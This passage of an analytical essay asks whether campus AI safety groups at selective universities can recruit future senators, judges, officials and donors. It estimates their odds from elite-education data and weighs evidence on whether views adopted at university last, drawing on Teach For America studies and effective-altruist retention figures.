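The Sutton Trust, a social-mobility charity, surveyed people in Britain's top jobs for *Elitist Britain 2025* (2025) and found that 21 percent had gone to Oxford or Cambridge, compared with fewer than 1 percent of the population.

Oxbridge graduates are most common at the top of the law and the civil service, where they make up 75 percent of senior judges and 66 percent of permanent secretaries, the officials who run government departments. Their share of permanent secretaries has risen by 10 points since 2019, but there are only about 40 of these posts, so this is a rise of roughly four people. Their share of diplomats has fallen by 7 points to 44 percent.

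Politicians in more senior posts are more likely to have gone to Oxford or Cambridge. The two universities educated 20 percent of MPs, 27 percent of junior ministers, 39 percent of the cabinet and 56 percent of the shadow cabinet, the opposition's leading team. A third of special advisers, whom ministers appoint to give them political advice, also went to Oxford or Cambridge, as did 37 percent of the heads and research directors of think tanks. People in all of these posts can affect national AI policy.

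Oxford and Cambridge graduates remained common among cabinet ministers and MPs after Labour won the 2024 election. The privately educated share of the cabinet fell from 39 percent in 2019 to 7 percent in 2025, but 39 percent of the 2025 cabinet had gone to Oxford or Cambridge. Among MPs, the privately educated share fell from 29 to 24 percent, while the Oxbridge share hardly changed. A recruiter at Oxford therefore doesn't need to predict which party will be in power.

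Oxbridge graduates hold a smaller share of the top jobs in business than in government. Among FTSE 100 companies, the hundred largest on the London Stock Exchange, 32 percent of chairs went to Oxbridge, but only 14 percent of chief executives did. Many of these leaders studied only abroad, and excluding them raises the shares to 45 and 25 percent. Someone who wants to reach the heads of British companies would also need to recruit in other countries.

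Outside London the pattern looks much like Smarick's. In the Scottish Parliament, only 1 percent of members went to Oxford or Cambridge, and in the Welsh Parliament 8 percent did. In the Northern Ireland Assembly, 41 percent of members went to a university in the Russell Group, an association of leading research universities, and most of those went to Queen's University Belfast. This matters less for AI than the equivalent gap in the United States, because the devolved parliaments have less power over technology companies than American states do.

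### Other countries, and older graduates

*Varieties of Economic Elites?* (Bühlmann, Christesen and colleagues, 2025) introduces the World Elite Database, which covers 3,543 people in 16 countries that together produce 54 percent of the world's output. The database includes people who run the largest companies, own the largest fortunes, or head the bodies that shape economic rules, such as ministries, central banks and business lobbies. Selecting people for the power they hold avoids Smarick's problem, because nobody is included for winning a prestigious prize or working for an elite employer.

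They report that people with economic power generally have advanced educational credentials. This doesn't show that they attended selective universities, since a doctorate from an obscure university is also an advanced credential. Most of these people were born in the country where they hold power, although the foreign-born share ranges from 1 percent in China to 45 percent in Britain. Most also seem to have studied in that country. A Big Think article that C C (2024) excerpted on a web forum says that 92 percent of American elites went to college in the United States and 85 percent of French elites studied in France. A forum excerpt is a weak source for exact numbers, but if they are roughly right, a student group at Harvard will do little for anyone who wants influence in France.

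Most of this evidence is old. The median age of the American economic elite in the database is 62, so half of its members were students more than forty years ago. Their education shows which colleges led to power then, but a recruiter needs to know which ones will lead to it in the 2040s or 2050s. The concentration shows some signs of slow decline, though none suggest that it will disappear within a generation. The Oxbridge share of Britain's top jobs fell from 24 percent in 2019 to 21 percent in 2025, partly because the Sutton Trust changed which jobs it counted. The share who had gone from a state comprehensive school to a university outside the Russell Group rose from 12 to 16 percent. In the American data, older groups of chief executives and House members were somewhat more likely than recent ones to have attended one of the 34 institutions.

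### AI companies and government AI bodies

The most useful figures for AI would cover the people who lead frontier labs and write their policies, and the officials who oversee those labs. None of these studies counts either group separately, so the evidence on both groups is thin and mostly indirect.

The closest thing to a count is in one of Smarick's endnotes. In 2024, executives at Meta, which trains its own large AI models, held 26 degrees from American institutions, 20 of them from Ivy-Plus universities. That proportion is much higher than for Fortune 500 chief executives, but it counts degrees rather than people and includes graduate degrees. Smarick offered it as proof that a company can be full of Ivy-Plus graduates and still be widely disliked.

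Several founders of the best-known AI companies attended selective universities, though it is easy to pick names that fit this pattern. Sam Altman of OpenAI left Stanford without a degree, Dario Amodei of Anthropic studied at Stanford and Princeton, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind went to Cambridge. Mark Zuckerberg attended Harvard, and Elon Musk went to the University of Pennsylvania. Counterexamples include Daniela Amodei, another of Anthropic's founders, who went to the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who took his first degree at the University of Warsaw.

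Figures for young technology companies in general are probably a better guide. In Wai and colleagues' data, 56 percent of billion-dollar start-up leaders had attended one of the 34 institutions, but 28 percent had attended an Ivy League university. Presumably many of the others went to Stanford or MIT. Leaders in Britain are less concentrated: 17 percent of the chief executives of its fastest-growing technology firms went to Oxford or Cambridge, and 42 percent went to school abroad. The list of those firms now includes more AI companies than it did in 2019. An AI lab that hires internationally may resemble these firms more than it resembles the British civil service.

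No comparable figures cover the staff of government AI bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. The British institute belongs to a government department, so a permanent secretary has authority over it, and two-thirds of permanent secretaries went to Oxbridge. But its technical staff do a different job, and many came from universities and AI companies. If a separate public body regulated AI instead, the closest figure would be for public-body chief executives, 23 percent of whom went to Oxbridge. The largest gap in the American evidence is that none of these studies cover congressional staff or agency officials, who draft much of the detail of AI policy.

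### Which posts relevant to AI are concentrated

Graduates of selective universities are most heavily represented in Britain's central government and in the highest courts of Britain and the United States. A recruiter who wants to influence British AI policy would struggle to find better universities than Oxford and Cambridge, whichever party is in office. Graduates of selective universities are also clearly overrepresented in the US Senate, although three-quarters of senators took their first degrees elsewhere. The same is true of technology start-ups if Stanford and MIT are counted with the Ivy League, and the American frontier labs are probably similar.

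The link between selective universities and political power is much weaker in the House of Representatives, where 12 percent of members have any Ivy League degree, and in state legislatures outside a few states. A federal AI law has to pass the House as well as the Senate, and state laws start with politicians who mostly went to college nearby. Military uses of AI depend partly on generals, few of whom attended the universities where AI safety groups have concentrated.

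Even when many people in powerful positions attended the same few universities, they may not have gone there as undergraduates. Eight of the nine Supreme Court justices in 2024 had attended law school at Harvard or Yale, but only three had been undergraduates at either. On the federal appeals courts, 41 percent of judges had a law degree from an Ivy-Plus university, while those universities enrol about 6 percent of today's law students. An organiser hoping to influence how courts treat AI companies would do better to start a reading group at Yale Law School than among computer science students at MIT, and one most concerned with military AI would probably begin at West Point.

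## A recruit's chance of reaching a position of influence

An Ivy-Plus student doesn't necessarily have a good chance of becoming a US senator, even though a quarter of senators went to an Ivy-Plus college. Similarly, hardly any very tall people play professional basketball, even though most players are very tall, because there are far more very tall people than places on teams.

Studies of leaders' education start with the people who hold a post and count how many went to certain universities. A recruiter starts with a room of students and needs to know how many of them will reach the post. Getting from the first figure to the second takes two more numbers, how many people newly enter the post each year and how many students graduate:

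chance for one graduate = (new holders of the post per year × the universities' share of them) ÷ the universities' graduates per year

The influence rationale needs this chance to be reasonably high, and it varies enormously from one kind of post to another.

### Senators and representatives

Between January 1995 and March 2016, 146 people entered the Senate for the first time, or about seven a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *First-Term Members of the House of Representatives and Senate, 64th-114th Congresses* (2016). Seats rarely open because senators stay so long. The Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* reports that senators in office in January 2025 had served an average of 11.2 years.

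If a quarter of the seven new senators in an average year went to Ivy-Plus colleges, those twelve colleges produce 1.75 senators a year. Chetty and colleagues use a class size of 1,650 students for an Ivy-Plus college, which would mean roughly 19,800 graduates a year from all twelve. An average graduate's chance of ever reaching the Senate is therefore about 1 in 11,000, assuming today's students reach it at the same rate as their predecessors.

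The same calculation gives about 1 in 470,000 for students at all other American colleges. A recruiter who chooses Princeton over a typical college therefore reaches students who are about 40 times as likely to become senators, although almost none of them will.

Comparing the universities' shares of different posts can also mislead, because some posts have more openings than others. Only 12 percent of House members have an Ivy League degree, about half the Ivy-Plus share of the Senate. But about 35 people enter the House for the first time each year, so an Ivy League graduate's chance of a House seat is roughly 1 in 3,000, better than the chance of a Senate seat. Even this estimate is too high, because the 12 percent includes members who earned only a law or other graduate degree at an Ivy League university.

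Suppose that ten Ivy-Plus groups each took 50 students a year through an introductory course, as CEA hoped its pilot groups would. If those 500 students had average odds, the ten groups together would recruit one future senator every 22 years. The 11 senators who took their seats at the start of January 2025 had a median age of 53.9, according to the Pew Research Center, and a student who is 20 now will reach that age in about 2060.

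### Supreme Court clerks

The odds are far better for some posts in law. Each justice of the US Supreme Court hires four clerks a year, recent law graduates who research cases and help draft opinions. *Supreme Court Clerk Hiring Watch* (Lat, 2025) lists 38 clerks for the term that began in October 2025, including two who work for retired justices. Clerks serve for one year, so the Court takes on about five times as many new clerks annually as the Senate gains new members.

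Most Supreme Court clerks come from a handful of law schools with small classes. On Lat's figures, Yale supplied 55 clerks over the five terms from 2021 to 2025 and Harvard supplied 40. Yale Law School has around 200 students in each year and Harvard about 500, according to Above the Law's *Supreme Court Clerk Hiring Watch* (2021). A Yale law student's chance of clerking at the Court is therefore about 1 in 18, and a Harvard law student's about 1 in 60. The numbers vary a lot from year to year. Yale had 14 clerks in the 2024 term and 7 in the next, while Chicago went from none to 7.

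Clerkships in the lower federal courts are even more common. Among 2025 law graduates, 3.19 percent went into a federal clerkship, compared with 23 percent at Yale and Chicago, 19 percent at Stanford and 17 percent at Harvard, according to Above the Law's *The Law Schools Where the Most Graduates Got Federal Clerkships* (2026). A reading group of 20 typical Yale law students would include four or five future federal clerks.

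But a clerkship is only a step towards a position of influence, because the judge makes the decisions and the clerk usually leaves after a year. *Some Are More Equal Than Others*, a study in the *Columbia Law Review*, traced 1,344 people who had clerked at the Supreme Court between 1980 and 2020. In 2021, 44 percent of them worked at law firms, 26 percent were academics, 10 percent worked in government and 7 percent were judges. Former Supreme Court clerks include six of the nine current justices and the senators Ted Cruz, Josh Hawley and Mike Lee.

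If Harvard's clerks are typical, about one Harvard law graduate in a thousand has clerked at the Court and was a judge in 2021. The lifetime chance is higher, because the figure includes graduates who were still in their twenties. A recruiter who counts a clerkship itself as influence will include many people who spend their careers defending companies in court.

### High earners and prestigious employers

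A recruit is more likely to earn a high income than to hold public office. Chetty and colleagues report that 11.4 percent of applicants to Ivy-Plus colleges later reach the top 1 percent of earners and 22.4 percent work at a prestigious firm. Those figures include the many applicants whom the colleges rejected, so students who attend presumably do somewhat better.

The difference arises because the Senate has only 100 seats for the whole country, while the top 1 percent of earners always includes one earner in a hundred, however many ambitious graduates there are. At the applicants' rates, each year's intake of the same 500 recruits would include about 57 future top earners and 112 future employees of prestigious firms. By comparison, it would take about 22 intakes to produce one senator.

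A recruiter who wants future donors, or broadly even sympathetic lawyers or bankers, can therefore work with an ordinary cross-section of students at these colleges. That won't work for recruiting future elected officials, because nearly all of these students will do something else.

These jobs also carry less influence than they seem to. Chetty and colleagues count hospitals and research institutions among their prestigious employers, and a junior analyst at a bank decides very little. Someone in the top 1 percent can give away a useful amount of money each year but doesn't control a fortune. The chance of going on to run a bank or own a fund must be much smaller than 11 percent.

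### The estimate for an Oxford PPE graduate

Christiano's 2014 estimate for 80,000 Hours divides power over public spending among groups, and then among the people in each group, without giving an explicit probability of winning office. It matches one year's budget with one year's graduates. A politician helps shape many budgets but shares influence over each one with colleagues from many graduating years, and Christiano treats these two effects as cancelling out.

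| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| PPE graduates' share of the influence that MPs and ministers have | 1/6 | Data, weighted by judgement |
| One capable, motivated graduate's share of that | 1/50 | Size of the course, plus conversations with students |
| MPs' and ministers' share of influence over policy | 1/8 | Judgement |
| Share of spending that policy determines | 1/2 | Judgement |
| Public spending in 2013 | £720 billion | Data |
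| Discount for unusual aims | 1/4 to 1 | Judgement |
| Discount for slow, indirect influence | 1/5 to 1/2 | Judgement |

The first fraction is based on a count of politicians who had studied PPE at Oxford, who made up about 5 percent of MPs and 20 to 25 percent of the cabinet and shadow cabinet. Which figure matters more depends on how much power ministers have compared with ordinary MPs, so Christiano chose a value in between, about 15 percent, or roughly a sixth.

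For the second fraction, Christiano began with the 200 or so British students who take PPE each year. Conversations with PPE students suggested that between a fifth and a third were committed to a political career, which leaves about 40 to 67 serious competitors. Each might then expect about a fiftieth of the group's influence.

Christiano arrived at the eighth by giving half of all influence over policy to voters, half of the remainder to officials, regulators and international bodies, and half of what was then left to party figures and financial interests outside Parliament. Having found no academic consensus, Christiano based this split on a few political memoirs, the news and a textbook. The next factor of one half allows for the gap between what ministers decide and what civil servants do with the money.

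Together the first four fractions give the graduate 1/4,800 of the budget, or £150 million, which Christiano then reduced to account for the constraints on politicians. A politician whose goals few colleagues share has to bargain for support, then bargain again later when new ministers may reverse the decision. This could reduce the politician's influence by up to three-quarters. Ministers can also usually change policy only slightly, so much of their effect comes through precedents and expectations that later politicians inherit. That may suit someone with a broad aim, such as a larger welfare state, but it makes a specific project hard to achieve. The final range is £7.5 million to £75 million, and the influence of a recruit who wants a particular rule for testing AI models is probably near the bottom of it.

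The budget, the size of the course and the number of PPE graduates in office are solid inputs. The other inputs are judgements, and Christiano expected further research to lower the result. The estimate also concerns money, whereas a politician who cared about AI risk would probably do more through regulation. Christiano thought the same method might work for regulation but would be much harder to apply.

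Christiano assigned Oxford and Cambridge graduates a third of the influence among MPs and ministers and divided it among 8,000 students a year. That gives £1.9 million per student, or about £94,000 to £940,000 after the discounts. The published range of £1 million to £10 million includes a further multiplier of ten, a guess at the difference it makes if a student intends to enter politics. An organiser who meets a random Cambridge student should use the lower range, which is an eightieth of the figure for the motivated PPE graduate.

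80,000 Hours' later work on politics relies less on this kind of model. Its *What are your chances of getting elected to Congress, if you try?* (2015) counts how many people from a given background have succeeded, then guesses that members of Congress can redirect about a tenth of federal spending. The organisation's newer review of US electoral politics gives no odds of winning. According to the review, most campaigns lose, but many lower offices attract little competition. In 2024, for example, six candidates for California's state assembly had no opponent in their primaries.

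### Ambition and record

A recruiter can choose students by predicting who will gain power, but giving them career advice also requires knowing what causes people to gain it. Former congressional staff are far more likely than other people to win seats in Congress, partly because they learn the work and meet the right people, and partly because they were already obsessed with politics. 80,000 Hours couldn't separate the two effects. A recruiter can still look for future legislators among congressional staff, but advising a recruit to take a staff job in order to win a seat assumes that the job itself helps.

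A recruiter who only needs to predict which students will reach positions of influence can ask about their plans and look at what they have already done, as well as considering which university they attend. The table below shows how much this extra information can change the odds.

| Group | Post | Chance for the whole group | Narrower group | Chance for the narrower group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
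| Oxford graduates | MP | 1 in 500 | PPE graduates | 1 in 125 |
| Harvard law graduates | Member of Congress | 1 in 375 | Those who would seriously consider running | 1 in 8 to 1 in 12 |
| Former congressional staff | Member of Congress | 1 in 330 | Those who hope to run | 1 in 40 |
| Harvard law graduates | Supreme Court clerk | 1 in 67 | Those graduating *magna cum laude*, the second-highest honours | 1 in 9 |

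The clerkship figures come from *Some Are More Equal Than Others*, which uses the records of about 23,000 Harvard graduates. The other figures are rough estimates by 80,000 Hours. For Harvard and Congress, 80,000 Hours started with 18 alumni in office and about 20,000 living graduates aged 40 to 75, then allowed for Congress's membership turning over about three times during those 35 years. Contacts at the law school guessed that between one student in 30 and one in 50 would seriously consider running. Dividing the overall odds by that fraction gives the much better odds in the last column.

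The division is valid only if everyone who eventually wins a seat was already thinking about running at law school. If half of Harvard's future members of Congress first considered it at 40, the ambitious students' chances are half the estimate. The estimate for staff has the same weakness, and it also relies on the writer's intuition that one in eight staff hope to run.

A student's record, such as a union presidency, is harder to fake than ambition. Carl Shulman, who made 80,000 Hours' estimates for Oxford, looked up 22 former presidents of the student union and the Oxford Union debating society, starting with those of 1974, and found that four had become MPs. The often-repeated 1 in 3 chance applies only to presidents who went on to seek office, and it depends on an assumption about those Shulman couldn't trace. Shulman also left out three foreign presidents, including Benazir Bhutto,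 who later became prime minister of Pakistan.

Even four out of 22 is about 90 times the rate for Oxford graduates in general. By comparison, Oxford graduates are 40 times as likely to serve as an MP as a random Briton, whose chance Shulman put at 1 in 20,000. A sample of 22 is too small for a precise estimate, but an organiser at Oxford would clearly learn more from the list of student officers than from knowing that someone attends Oxford.

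After adjusting for the college attended, Chetty and colleagues found that high academic ratings from admissions officers predicted later success, but high ratings for extracurricular activities and leadership traits did not. They measured success by earnings, graduate school and employers, so the extracurricular and leadership ratings might still predict political office. Even so, holding many leadership roles at school seems a poor reason to expect a recruit to become influential.

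The university's name also helps somewhat even when a graduate's academic record is known. Among Harvard law graduates with *magna cum laude* honours, 15.6 percent of those who had been undergraduates at Harvard, Yale or Princeton clerked at the Supreme Court, compared with 7.4 percent of those from outside a list of 22 selective colleges. Connections may explain part of the gap. Lat (2026), in *Supreme Court Clerk Hiring Watch*, thinks that the lower-court judge an applicant has worked for may matter even more than the law school, and notes that many clerks are the children of judges, law professors and prominent lawyers.

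Few legislators have a technical background, so even 1 in 11,000 may be too high an estimate of a recruit's chance of becoming one if thefellow members of a campus AI safety group are mostly computer scientists. The chance could be many times higher for recruits to a group at the same university that sought out student politicians and law students who plan to run for office.

### When long odds are worth taking

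Supporters of the influence rationale can accept all these odds and still argue that the stakes are large enough to make up for them. In the 2015 article, 80,000 Hours divided the federal budget equally among the 535 members of Congress, which came to about $7.5 billion each. If a member can redirect a tenth of that, a 1 in 100 chance of a seat is worth $7.5 million in redirected spending for every year in office.

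The same reasoning applies to the average Ivy-Plus student. A 1 in 11,000 chance of directing $750 million a year is worth about $68,000 a year, or roughly $800,000 over the 12 years that 80,000 Hours gives as the average stay in Congress. Few introductory courses cost nearly that much per student, so long odds alone don't refute the argument.

But the $800,000 estimate holds only if the recruit keeps the conviction, wouldn't have formed it anyway and arrives in time. If each of these conditions has a one in four chance of being met, the estimate falls to about $13,000. Christiano's heaviest discount for unusual and specific aims cuts that to around $640. Whether the course is still worth running at that value depends on a series of guesses.

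Supporters of Carrick Flynn, an effective altruist and researcher who ran for Congress in Oregon in 2022, relied on similar reasoning. *EA Shouldn't Try to Exercise Direct Political Power*, a critical post on the EA Forum, quotes the argument that even a chance of success below 1 percent justified the effort, because the White House's plan for preventing pandemics could save millions of lives. Flynn lost the primary with about half as many votes as the winner. A single defeat doesn't refute an argument that accepts such low odds. But "below 1 percent" covers both 1 in 200 and 1 in 20,000, and the expected benefit is a hundred times greater at 1 in 200.

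Someone who backs long shots also needs to back many of them. With 500 recruits a year at average odds, there is about a 40 percent chance that twenty years of recruiting would produce no senator. A large funder could accept that risk, but it would learn very little in that time about whether its methods worked. Shulman adds that the value of a position has to keep growing with its power. A prime minister influences so much that a supporter would need to explain how all that influence could be put to good use, particularly for causes that can absorb only modest resources.

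Recruiting students looks more worthwhile if those who don't reach top positions still achieve something. 80,000 Hours points out that law, congressional staff work and state politics are decent careers in themselves, and that someone who gives up on Congress at 35 can take their skills and contacts elsewhere. A sound estimate would therefore multiply the value of each role a recruit might reach, including adviser and donor, by the chance of reaching it, and add up the results, rather than count only Senate seats.

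## Whether views adopted at university last

A student who joins an AI safety group at 20 and reaches the Senate at the usual age will have to keep caring about AI for about 34 years. Someone who rises fast in a young technology company might need to do so for only ten. The third premise is that the student's concern lasts that long and wouldn't have developed without the group. Campus AI safety groups are too new for anyone to have followed their members for decades, so the evidence comes from other students and other causes.

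### The impressionable years

Zabel's claim that students are at a critical age for new values resembles the impressionable-years hypothesis in political psychology. According to this hypothesis, people change their attitudes readily in late adolescence and early adulthood, but this openness drops steeply soon afterwards and stays low for the rest of their lives. In *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change*, Krosnick and Alwin (1989) tested it against the increasing-persistence hypothesis, under which people grow gradually more resistant to change throughout life. The increasing-persistence hypothesis predicts that attitudes are clearly more stable at 50 than at 35, whereas the impressionable-years hypothesis predicts that they are about equally stable at those ages and less stable only among the young.

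Krosnick and Alwin used American election surveys from 1956 to 1960, 1972 to 1976, and 1980, in which interviewers questioned the same people more than once. Someone who gives two different answers may have changed their mind or may have answered carelessly. Statistical models can separate the two if there are enough interviews, because real changes build up over time, unlike careless answers. After allowing for this, Krosnick and Alwin found that the results fitted the impressionable-years hypothesis and contradicted its rival. People aged 66 to 83 gave less consistent answers, but only because their answers contained more random error. Some later researchers, however, think people become easier to persuade again in old age.

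The finding supports recruiting young people, but it is a problem for groups that recruit them very early. A student persuaded at 19 is still impressionable at 23, in a first job, among colleagues who may never have heard of the group. A reading group for law students or doctoral students might persuade fewer people but keep more of them. People over 30 can change their views too, since short courses seem to have changed how even sitting judges decide cases. Each set of surveys also covered four years at most, so Krosnick and Alwin compared people of different ages and did not follow anyone for decades to see whether their views lasted.

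### Bennington and Michigan

The psychologist Theodore Newcomb followed people for decades. In 1934 he took a job at Bennington, a new women's college in Vermont whose students were wealthy and often came from deeply conservative families. Converse recounts in *Theodore Mead Newcomb*, a memoir of his colleague, how Newcomb tracked the students' politics through their degrees. This was in the middle of the Depression, and the students grew steadily more liberal with each year at the college. Those most involved in college life and most respected by the other students changed the most.

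Newcomb went back to the same women around 1960, when they were middle-aged. Converse calls the stability of their views impressive, and it was as clear among the women whose views had changed at college as among those who had arrived liberal. Newcomb was finishing another round of interviews when he died in 1984, about fifty years after the study began. Henry and Sears (2009) cite the resulting book, along with other long-running surveys, as evidence that party identification is among the most stable attitudes pollsters measure.

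These findings are about as favourable as a supporter of the influence rationale could hope for, since the women who became liberal at Bennington stayed liberal, and the natural leaders had changed most. But the women were not randomly assigned to Bennington, and many other Americans moved left under Roosevelt. Women who graduated as liberals could also choose husbands and friends who agreed with them, which may partly explain why their views lasted. Newcomb was not a neutral observer either, as he had joined the Socialist Party before he arrived and helped to organise student political groups at Bennington.

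The biggest difference from an AI safety group is that students at the small Vermont college were under more pressure to change their views. They lived together for years while liberal politics was becoming normal there. A campus AI safety group meets for an hour or two a week, and most people at the university are thinking about other things.

In a panel study of a broader group, which started in Michigan, researchers surveyed high-school students and their parents in 1965 and returned to the same cohort in 1973, 1982 and 1997, when 935 people remained. Gayman (2019), in *Contrary to folk wisdom, political beliefs stable over time*, reports that political scientists at the University of Nebraska–Lincoln found three-quarters of them politically stable over those 32 years. Four-fifths of those who changed became more conservative, so about 20 percent of the panel moved right and 5 percent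 moved left.

People often cite this result as a sign that youthful convictions last, but it also suggests that recruiters may find students' views hard to change. The panel began before any of its members had gone to university, and most members' politics in their late forties still resembled their politics in high school, so neither university nor anything else had changed them very much. The Nebraska researchers couldn't say whether the stability came from genes, upbringing or the impressionable years. The panel is good evidence that people keep their broad political leanings, but it can't show that newly acquired convictions last, because most of its members never acquired any.

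### Teach For America

The best causal evidence comes from Teach For America (TFA), a programme that set out to do something much like what the influence rationale describes. TFA recruits high-achieving graduates, most of them straight from university, to teach for two years in schools in poor areas. Its founder, Wendy Kopp, developed the idea in her undergraduate thesis at Princeton. *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (Dobbie and Fryer, 2015) reports that 12 percent of Ivy League seniors applied in 2010.

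Teach for America (TFA) wants its teachers to help children now, but it also wants to shape the teachers' values and careers so that they will change the school system later. Education Next's *How Teach for America Affects Beliefs about Education* lists former TFA teachers who went on to run the education departments of Massachusetts, Tennessee and Rhode Island, and others who founded large networks of charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run. A TFA spin-off, Leadership for Educational Equity, helps alumni run for office.

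People who volunteer to teach in poor schools already think differently about poverty, so comparing Teach For America (TFA) teachers with other graduates would reveal little about the programme's effect. Regression discontinuity avoids this problem when an organisation admits people by a score. TFA scores everyone who reaches its final interview, and applicants above a certain cutoff are far more likely to get an offer. Applicants just above the cutoff should be much like those just below it, so which side they fall on is close to luck. If the two groups hold different views years later, the programme is the likely cause. Neither interviewers nor applicants know the cutoff, because TFA scores people months before it knows how many places it will have, so interviewers can't raise a favourite's score just enough to pass.

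The cutoff isn't absolute. Some people above it turn the job down, and some below it get in anyway. In the larger of the two main studies, crossing the line raised the chance of becoming a TFA teacher by 30 percentage points. The researchers therefore had to scale up the differences they saw:

effect of serving = (jump in the view at the cutoff) ÷ (jump in participation at the cutoff)

A reported effect of 12 points thus corresponds to a raw difference of about 3.6 points between the two groups of applicants. The calculation also multiplies any error in the raw difference by more than three.

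That study began in 2015, when Katharine Conn, Virginia Lovison and Cecilia Mo invited 91,752 people who had reached the final stage between 2007 and 2013 to take an online survey. They received 19,332 complete responses, or 21 percent. Serving in TFA made people about 10 points more likely to reject the statement that poor families value education less than rich ones, and 8.5 points more likely to agree that "systemic injustices perpetuate inequity throughout society". It also made them 11 points more likely to think that every American child could have the chance of an excellent education, and 8 points more likely to think that teachers who try hard can get through to the most difficult students.

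These changes did not lead TFA teachers to adopt a whole package of policies. Education Next reports no difference between them and similar non-participants in support for teachers' unions, national curriculum standards, performance pay or funding schools according to need. On school choice, TFA teachers moved away from the position many people associate with the programme. They were 12 points less likely than non-participants to support the expansion of good charter schools, and 11 points less likely to support vouchers for private schools. They were also less supportive of reducing standardised testing.

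Dobbie and Fryer had earlier used the same method on applicants from 2007, surveying them in 2010 and 2011. They too found large effects on beliefs about education. People who had served were 35.5 percentage points more likely to believe the achievement gap is solvable, and 43 points more likely to work in education about a year after finishing. General political beliefs, such as calling oneself a liberal or wanting more spending on welfare, didn't change significantly, though the sample was too small to rule out moderate shifts.

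Dobbie and Fryer also surveyed people who had applied between 2003 and 2006 to see whether the effects lasted. In those years, TFA admitted applicants who met one of six combinations of minimum scores, so they compared people who met a combination with people who didn't, controlling for each score. The effects were similar five years after the end of service. Mo and Conn (2018), in *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?*, drew on more than 32,000 applicants and found that service moved advantaged graduates towards the beliefs of disadvantaged Americans. According to Education Next, these graduates tend to keep those beliefs.

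The findings call for caution because fewer than a third of the people contacted replied to either of the two main surveys, though Dobbie and Fryer found no sign that the response rate jumped at the cutoff. Former teachers may also feel obliged to give answers that reflect well on the programme. That might lead them to overstate their faith in teachers, but it would hardly explain why they became less supportive of charter schools.

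Conn, Lovison and Mo also tried to show that the teaching itself, and not just the offer of a place, changed people. As one check, they noted that the estimated effect of getting an offer is smaller than the effect of serving. This would be true either way, because the cutoff changes who gets an offer more than it changes who serves, so the same difference in views is divided by a larger number. They also compared people who accepted an offer with people who declined one, and found differences on 15 of 19 questions. This comparison is more informative, though people who decline may differ in ways that no survey records.

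A programme can therefore change future leaders for at least several years without giving them the policy views its supporters hope for or its critics fear. TFA's alumni include founders of charter school networks and a president of the Los Angeles teachers' union, who presumably agree that poor children deserve better schools but disagree about how to provide them. An AI safety group should expect similar disagreements among its alumni. A student who becomes convinced that advanced AI is dangerous might later vote to slow it down, or might decide that careful people should build it first. A funder who counts both outcomes as successes is paying for a programme that produces more officials who worry about AI, and has no particular reason to expect better laws from them.

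TFA also demands far more of people than a reading group does. Its teachers work full-time for two years among the people the programme is meant to help. If teaching changed their views, an introductory course should have a much smaller effect, and two years of early work in AI policy or safety research would be a closer parallel.

### How many effective altruists stay

Effective altruists have tried to count how many members leave the movement. In *Empirical data on value drift*, Joey (2018) tracked 38 people he had met in his first year in the movement, all of whom had called themselves effective altruists for at least six months and had acted on it, for example by running a local group. He classed 16 as "50 percent" people, for whom the movement came first in most big decisions, and 22 as "10 percent" people, for whom it was one factor among several. Five years later, 9 of the 16 and 8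 of the 22 were still at the same level. Joey put the overall loss at roughly half, which includes some people who had become less committed but hadn't left. The figure is probably too low, because he counted only people he had kept in touch with.

Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours later produced lower estimates, reported in *Retention in EA* (West 2021). One source was the attendance list for a weekend retreat that CEA held in 2014. About 10 of the 69 people on it, or 14 percent, had dropped out after six years. Todd counted people as still involved if they did at least as much as keep a pledge to donate 10 percent of their income, so someone who went from running an organisation to only donating that much would not count as a dropout. He estimated that 20 percent of the roughly 2,000 most engaged people in the movement would leave within five years.

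The last column below shows what would happen if each five-year rate stayed the same for 20 years.

| Group | Estimate by | Lost in five years | Remaining after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged, with close ties to others in the movement | Todd | 10% | 66% |
| The 2,000 or so most engaged | Todd | 20% | 41% |
| Keen, but without close ties | Todd | 30% | 24% |
| Took the giving pledge, not otherwise involved | Todd | 40% | 13% |
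| 38 early members | Joey | about 50% | 6% |

At average odds, ten Ivy-Plus groups would recruit one future senator every 22 years. If recruits leave at Todd's 20 percent rate, 22 percent will still be committed after 34 years, which works out to one committed senator per century. At Joey's rate, fewer than 1 percent will still be committed, which works out to fewer than one committed senator every two thousand years.

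The last figure is unreliable because the rate at which people leave almost certainly doesn't stay constant. Todd, commenting on Joey's post, expected it to fall over time and thought that someone who stays from age 20 to 30 has a good chance of staying for the rest of their career. One reason for a fall is that the people most likely to leave tend to go early, so the rate drops even if no individual becomes more loyal. Suppose that half of a group's members have a 50 percent chance of leaving in any five years and the other half have a 5 percent chance. The group loses 27.5 percent of its members in the first five years. If that rate stayed constant, 28 percent would remain after 20 years, but with these two kinds of members 44 percent would.

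The best recent data show this pattern clearly. Giving What We Can runs the 10 percent pledge and records the donations that its members report. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, fitted a curve to the share of pledgers who record a donation in each year *t* after they sign:

P(*t*) = 27.8% + (59.4% − 27.8%) × (1 − 0.48)^*t*

The share of people recording donations starts at 59 percent, falls to 44 percent a year later and reaches 29 percent after five years, then hardly changes. If this pattern held for 20 years, someone still recording donations in the fifth year would very likely be recording them in the twentieth.

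The curve rests on about ten years of data and could be too low or too high. Members don't have to record their gifts, so some who stop recording may still be giving, although surveys of non-recorders gave Whitfield little reason to think that most of them are. The records also include regular donations that people set up and may later have stopped without reporting it, so the true floor could be lower. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* has since concluded that pledgers drop out faster than it had estimated, though those who stay give more over time. People who try a temporary pledge before taking the lifelong one stay at much higher rates, as one would expect if the trial screens out less committed people.

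There are also reasons to think the early estimates were too low. Joey pointed out in 2018 that most effective altruists were young and hadn't started families, and that the movement had not yet been through a serious scandal. It went through one in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's company collapsed.

All of these figures describe people who had already made some commitment, and most students who sign up for an introductory course haven't. An organiser who uses Todd's 20 percent has to count only the few who become highly engaged as recruits. Applying the retention rate of the keenest members to everyone who attends would give a number many times too high.

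### General values and a single cause

For the influence rationale, the usual definitions of dropping out measure the wrong thing, and they err in both directions.

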